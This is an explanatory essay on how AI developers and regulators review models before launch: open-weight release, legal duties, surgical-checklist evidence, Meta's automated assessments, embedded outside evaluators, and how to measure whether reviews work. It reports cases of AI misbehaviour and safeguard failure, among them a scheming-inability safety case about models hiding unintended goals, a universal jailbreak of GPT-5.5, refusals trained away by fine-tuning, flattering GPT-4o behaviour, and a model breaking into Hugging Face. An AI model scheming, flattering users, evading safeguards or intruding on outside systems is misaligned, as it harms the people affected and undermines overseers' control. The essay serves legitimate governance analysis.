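The decision to release a model's weights therefore depends almost entirely on the capability test. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights can reopen the review, and testers fine-tune the model before testing it if they expect outsiders to be able to do so. This is the right test because outsiders will have access to whatever the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals. If the fine-tuned version exceeds a threshold, the developer will have few safeguards to describe in a Safeguards Report.

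A pass is also less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. OpenAI regards any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model. If somebody finds a method a year after launch that takes a model over a threshold, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it is hosted, but can do neither if the weights are public. The review should therefore require an open-weight model to fall below the threshold by a margin. Developers could also host the model for six months, see what people try to do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

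There are still good reasons to publish weights. The online shop could run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no supplier would receive its customers' emails or be able to change the model without telling the shop. Researchers could examine the model without asking for permission. For a model that can't do much harm, those benefits easily justify the release.

Developers also argue that a release adds little danger if a similar model is already available. OpenAI's framework accepts a version of this argument by allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but they still let the least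 careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If that developer has published the model's weights, the influence is permanent because nobody can withdraw the model.

### What outsiders require and what they offer

Most of the practices described in this section are voluntary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Companies have begun to let outside assessors work on their premises, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups doing this, including METR and Apollo Research. None of these arrangements lets the outsiders block a launch.

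The binding duties mostly concern information.

| Check | Status | What the developer must do | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's three-stage review | Voluntary | Whatever OpenAI has promised | Reputation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary | Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Reputation |
| CAISI testing | Voluntary | Give access under an agreement | The agreement |
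| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a framework and a report before deployment; report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Binding; its code of practice is voluntary | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | Fines, and powers to restrict a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

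New York's publication duties will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), which also gives the incident deadlines. In Europe, a developer can sign the code of practice to show how it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

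A company's voluntary promises can become binding if it puts them in the document it uses to comply with the law. For SB 53, OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework's definition of serious risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the level in the Preparedness Framework. It also requires OpenAI to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning false, which a later reviewer needs in order to recognise a material change. But OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law, so California probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only there.

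The legal framework also covers staff use only in part. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Amodei's proposed law would instead require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or lets its staff use one. The government could then block training, staff use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over the government's decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

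## Whether reviews prevent harm

Developers can carry out every step described so far and still release something that hurts people. A review prevents a particular harm only if four things are true:

1. The questions reach the harm.
2. The answers are true.
3. Somebody can block the launch or attach a condition to it, and does so.
4. The system that runs is the one the reviewers examined.

If each of these holds for 80% of harms, independently of the others, the review stops

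0.8^4 ≈ 41%

of them. To stop 80%, each would have to hold about 95% of the time. It also matters a lot which one a company improves. Suppose three of them hold 95% of the time, but reviewers who object get their way only 30% of the time. The review then stops 26% of harms. Perfect questions would raise that to 27%, while reviewers who got their way 60% of the time would raise it to 51%.

The four conditions probably aren't independent. The review could stop as many as 80% of harms if the same careless teams cause every kind of failure, but only 20% if each kind of failure affects different harms. The calculation also leaves out problems that a team fixes because it knows a review is coming. A developer who expects a question about delivery addresses may remove them from the order tool a month before the review, and the meeting's records won't show that change.

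### What surgical checklists achieved

Medicine has better evidence than the AI industry on whether a fixed set of questions prevents harm. Operating theatre staff use a surgical safety checklist to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in several countries adopted one. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%. Deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

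Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists, which allowed a similar but much larger comparison. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) and found no significant fall in deaths or complications. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

Defenders of checklists replied that Ontario's staff may not have used them properly. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the hospitals' own reports of compliance. Complications fell by 36% in the first study and by 1% in Ontario. Improper use is a plausible explanation, but it can't easily account for the whole gap. If a checklist cuts complications by 36% when staff use it properly and does nothing otherwise, Ontario's staff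 would have used it properly in only about 3% of operations. Both figures have margins of error, but the share would still have to be very low.

The first study probably overstated the effect, at least for hospitals like Ontario's. It had no randomly chosen comparison group, and hospitals that introduce a checklist may also improve in other ways. Patient Safety Solutions notes that outcomes improved even though staff didn't complete every item, and that people disagree about whether the checklist or a change in "culture" caused the improvement. The first study's hospitals, where 11% of patients had complications, probably also had more preventable errors than Ontario's, where under 4% did, although part of that difference may come from how the two studies counted complications.

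Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 operations. In that study, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall infections and deaths barely changed. The researchers tested seven kinds of surgery separately, and seven tests at the usual 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive even if nothing has changed.

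Better evidence for checklists comes from Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of more than five million hospital admissions, in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general advance in medicine is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

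Checklists probably help where there are many errors to prevent and staff take them seriously. That is only moderately encouraging for AI reviews, because surgery is an easier case. Surgeons perform the same operations thousands of times, so checklist writers know which errors to ask about, and the results are clear within a month. AI reviewers ask broader questions about a product that may be unlike anything the company has launched. The review of the GPT-4o update failed at the first step, choosing what to check, because it included no test for flattery.

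The Ontario result is more useful as a warning about compulsory reviews. Every company can file the required form without anyone thinking about the answers, and a regulator who measured success by counting forms would miss this.

### Teams that describe their own systems

Reviewers learn most of what they know about a system from the people who built it and want to launch it. Meta relies on those people's answers more than most companies do. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team then verifies its own compliance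 with the requirements. People still review some projects, but mostly when the product team asks them to.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, including how fast they launch. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic and thought automation could cut duplicated work as long as people kept checking it.

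Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results. The documents described by Allyn and Bond show that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to call low-risk. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". In Sherman's account, people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. For example, a new product might go through a fixed set of rules on deleting data.

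Sherman's description is reassuring about the rules but not about the accuracy of the teams' answers. If a team wrongly writes that its feature doesn't collect location data, a good rule will produce the wrong decision whether a person or a machine applies it. The option to ask for a human review doesn't help much, because a team that has overlooked a risk has no reason to ask.

Audits would show Meta that such errors occur but would correct few of them. Suppose Meta automates 9,000 reviews a year, 5% of them rely on a questionnaire with a false answer that matters, and auditors recheck 90 questionnaires. The auditors would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 450 faulty questionnaires, but on average they would find only four or five. The roll-out was speeding up in April and May 2025, and neither Allyn and Bond nor IAPP reports any audit results, so these accounts don't show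 whether the answers became less reliable.

Surveys suggest that AI products often fail after passing internal tests. Kota reports that in surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release had, in the past year, shipped an agent or other language-model feature that passed their tests and later failed in use. In the October 2026 survey the figure was 42%, and about half of those failures reached customers.

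These numbers sound worse than they are because the surveys counted companies, not products. If a company ships ten features a year and each has a 5% chance of failing after it passes, the company has a 40% chance of at least one failure. Kota cites the figures without a sample size, and readers who answer a survey about AI reliability may have had more trouble than most. A failure in use could also mean anything from a crash to a serious injury. The surveys have no figure for companies that didn't test, so they can't show whether testing helps.

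In October, 24% of respondents let AI agents change live systems without human review, and they reported far more failures that testing had missed than the others did. Human review may have prevented failures at the other companies. But companies that skip it may also use more agents or release changes more often, and either would produce more failures.

One way to get truer answers is to have outsiders ask the questions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype process in which outside assessors interview everyone involved, including users and the people affected, and compare their answers with data and test results. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags documents at a large company and one that allocates housing help at a public agency, then interviewed six experts about the process. It turned up problems specific to each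 system. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and on only two systems. They also say that long-term studies in several fields would be needed to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

### Who can stop a launch

Kim and colleagues designed their process to be constructive and possibly voluntary. The assessors recommend improvements, and the company decides what to do. This may get people to speak more openly, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose advice the company ignores.

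It can be hard to tell whether a review has any connection to a launch decision. Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing goals its developer didn't intend while hiding this. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need two things to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

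*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after spending about four person-months on the safety case. They couldn't establish whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise. It didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify what would make it invalid, although it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers deliberately improve to make products more useful.

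The reviewers also challenged the first step of the argument. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though the Knight Capital loss does not. This is a serious problem for the safety case, and the developer's own staff could have found it before publication by looking for counterexamples.

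The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and no part in its decision. They call the case unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and they praise the company for publishing it, since they couldn't otherwise have examined or criticized it.

OpenAI's embedded assessors should be able to see much more. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, and in November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and others appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

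| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that only staff use |
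| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. In return, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

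Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scope of the assessments in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that talking to staff helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

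The first dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and said discussions were continuing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Outsiders can't tell who is right about what the two sides agreed. But it is useful to know that they disagree, and the public knows only because Apollo kept the right to describe its limits.

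These pilots may well make the answers more accurate, but someone inside the company still has to act on the findings. Employees need to feel safe objecting, and whether they can is in dispute too. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI dismissed them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

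Launches sometimes stop, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's earlier pause in work on Astra may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

Governments can also intervene without a licensing system. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a limited release in June 2026 and that Anthropic had already revoked access to two models because of a Commerce Department directive. Altman told staff that OpenAI did not prefer this arrangement for the long term.

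These cases show that reviewers can block a launch, but not that they often do. To estimate how often reviewers' objections succeed, outsiders would need to know how many launches the reviewers objected to. The number of refusals alone would be misleading, because a company with no refusals might have reviewers who approve everything or teams that fix every fault before the review.

### Whether the reviewed system is the one that runs

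Even a review that changes a product can leave the final version untested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to verify the final configuration. The institute's test led to a fix, but its evidence concerned the version before the fix rather than the one customers received.

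Outside tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent incidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument for embedded evaluators, a service Apollo provides.

After launch, a company can check its records to see whether the system still behaves as reviewed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that data collected for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator often can't show this. Its main example is self-driving cars. California had companies report how often a person took over from the software during testing. These reports are a poor basis for ranking companies, though readers were tempted to use them that way, because a company that tests on empty suburban roads will report fewer takeovers than one that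 tests in a crowded city, even if its software is worse.

Lin and colleagues describe four kinds of mismatch. The online shop could run into all of them:

- **The measure isn't the thing that matters.** The shop's records show that staff completed the ten-minute check for every change. That says nothing about whether they filled it in correctly.
- **The amount of use has changed.** Wrongful refunds fall from 30 a day to 20 after an update, which looks like progress. But the shop has also started sending half of all refund requests to staff. If the assistant now pays 1,000 refunds a day instead of 2,000, its error rate has risen from 1.5% to 2%.
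- **The conditions have changed.** A low error rate in spring may not last through the Christmas season, when many customers are buying gifts and don't have the order number.
- **The operator controls the evidence.** The team that runs the assistant also decides what counts as a wrongful refund.

The last mismatch is the hardest to fix because the operator often has the only complete data. Lin and colleagues point to a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. The researchers could calculate crash rates because they had Waymo's mileage, which public crash databases lack. Lin and colleagues don't reject such studies, but they want companies to publish their definitions and assumptions and let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible. They also recommend settling what a dataset has to measure before anyone uses it to compare systems. For the shop, the review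 could specify "wrongful refunds per 1,000 paid, as judged by a clerk outside the team, on a random sample".

### The case for reviewing less

Weak evidence that reviews prevent harm matters more if reviews are expensive or the delays they cause lead to deaths. Suppose software that reads medical scans would save two lives a month, and a review delays it by three months, so six people die who would have been saved. If the review prevents 41% of the deaths that the software would otherwise cause, it is worth the delay only if the software would have killed at least 15 people without the review.

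A review can also do harm by making people overconfident. Suppose it stops 41% of harms, leaving 59%. A company that takes approval as proof of safety might remove a clerk, raise a spending limit or launch in more countries. If those decisions increase the risk by 69%, they cancel the whole benefit of the review, because 0.59 × 1.69 ≈ 1.

A limited release might teach a developer more than any review meeting could. OpenAI paused staff access to one model after monitoring revealed failures that its tests had missed, and it turned those failures into new tests. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI then restored limited staff access. On this view, developers should release early to a few people, watch closely and fix what goes wrong, because reviewers can't predict everything users will do.

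This is a good argument against long reviews of products whose mistakes a company can undo. The shop would learn more from two weeks of supervised refunds than from two more weeks of discussion. But somebody still has to choose the few people in the trial, limit what the system can reach, and decide what would end the trial. A design review makes these decisions when it approves a launch with conditions. OpenAI's trial worked because the company was monitoring the model and could withdraw it.

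Limited release works poorly when even the first failure must be prevented. The model that broke into Hugging Face wasn't available to the public, but it still harmed an outside company.

The medical example also assumes that the software can't be used until the review is over. A hospital could instead let it flag urgent scans for a radiologist during the review, but not let it dismiss scans as normal. That would save some of the six lives without risking the most dangerous kind of error. Delay does much less harm when a review can approve part of a product than when it must approve or reject the whole.

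### How to measure the effect

Companies give the most dangerous products the most thorough reviews, so those products may cause more incidents even if the reviews work well. Comparing products that had a full review with products that didn't would therefore be misleading. Comparing a company before and after it introduces reviews has the same weakness as the first checklist study, because the company will probably have changed its models, staff and products in the meantime.

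A large company could make a better comparison by taking moderate-risk products and randomly giving half a full review and half a short check. People who didn't know which kind of review each product had received would count serious incidents over the next six months, using the same definition for both groups, and adjust for how much customers used each product. The company should also record how long each review delayed the product and what users lost by waiting, because counting incidents would measure only the benefits of review.

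The trial would be feasible if serious incidents were fairly common. Suppose 10% of products with a short check have a serious incident, and a full review cuts that by 41%, to 5.9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 680 products in each group. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in a year, so it could probably find enough products. If only 1% of products had a serious incident, the trial would need about 7,400 in each group, or nearly six years of Microsoft's reviews.

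It would be wrong to give only a short check to half of the products that could kill somebody, so a company could instead plant known faults in test copies of these products and count how many the review removes. Suppose it plants 40 faults, such as an order tool that returns home addresses. The reviewers ask about 36 of them and get true answers about 27. They insist on fixes for 24, and 22 of those fixes are present in the versions that finally run. The review has removed 55% of the faults. False answers caused the biggest loss, so the company should spend more time checking teams' answers before it adds questions to the list. This test would somewhat overstate how well the questions work, because the company can plant only faults that somebody has already thought of.
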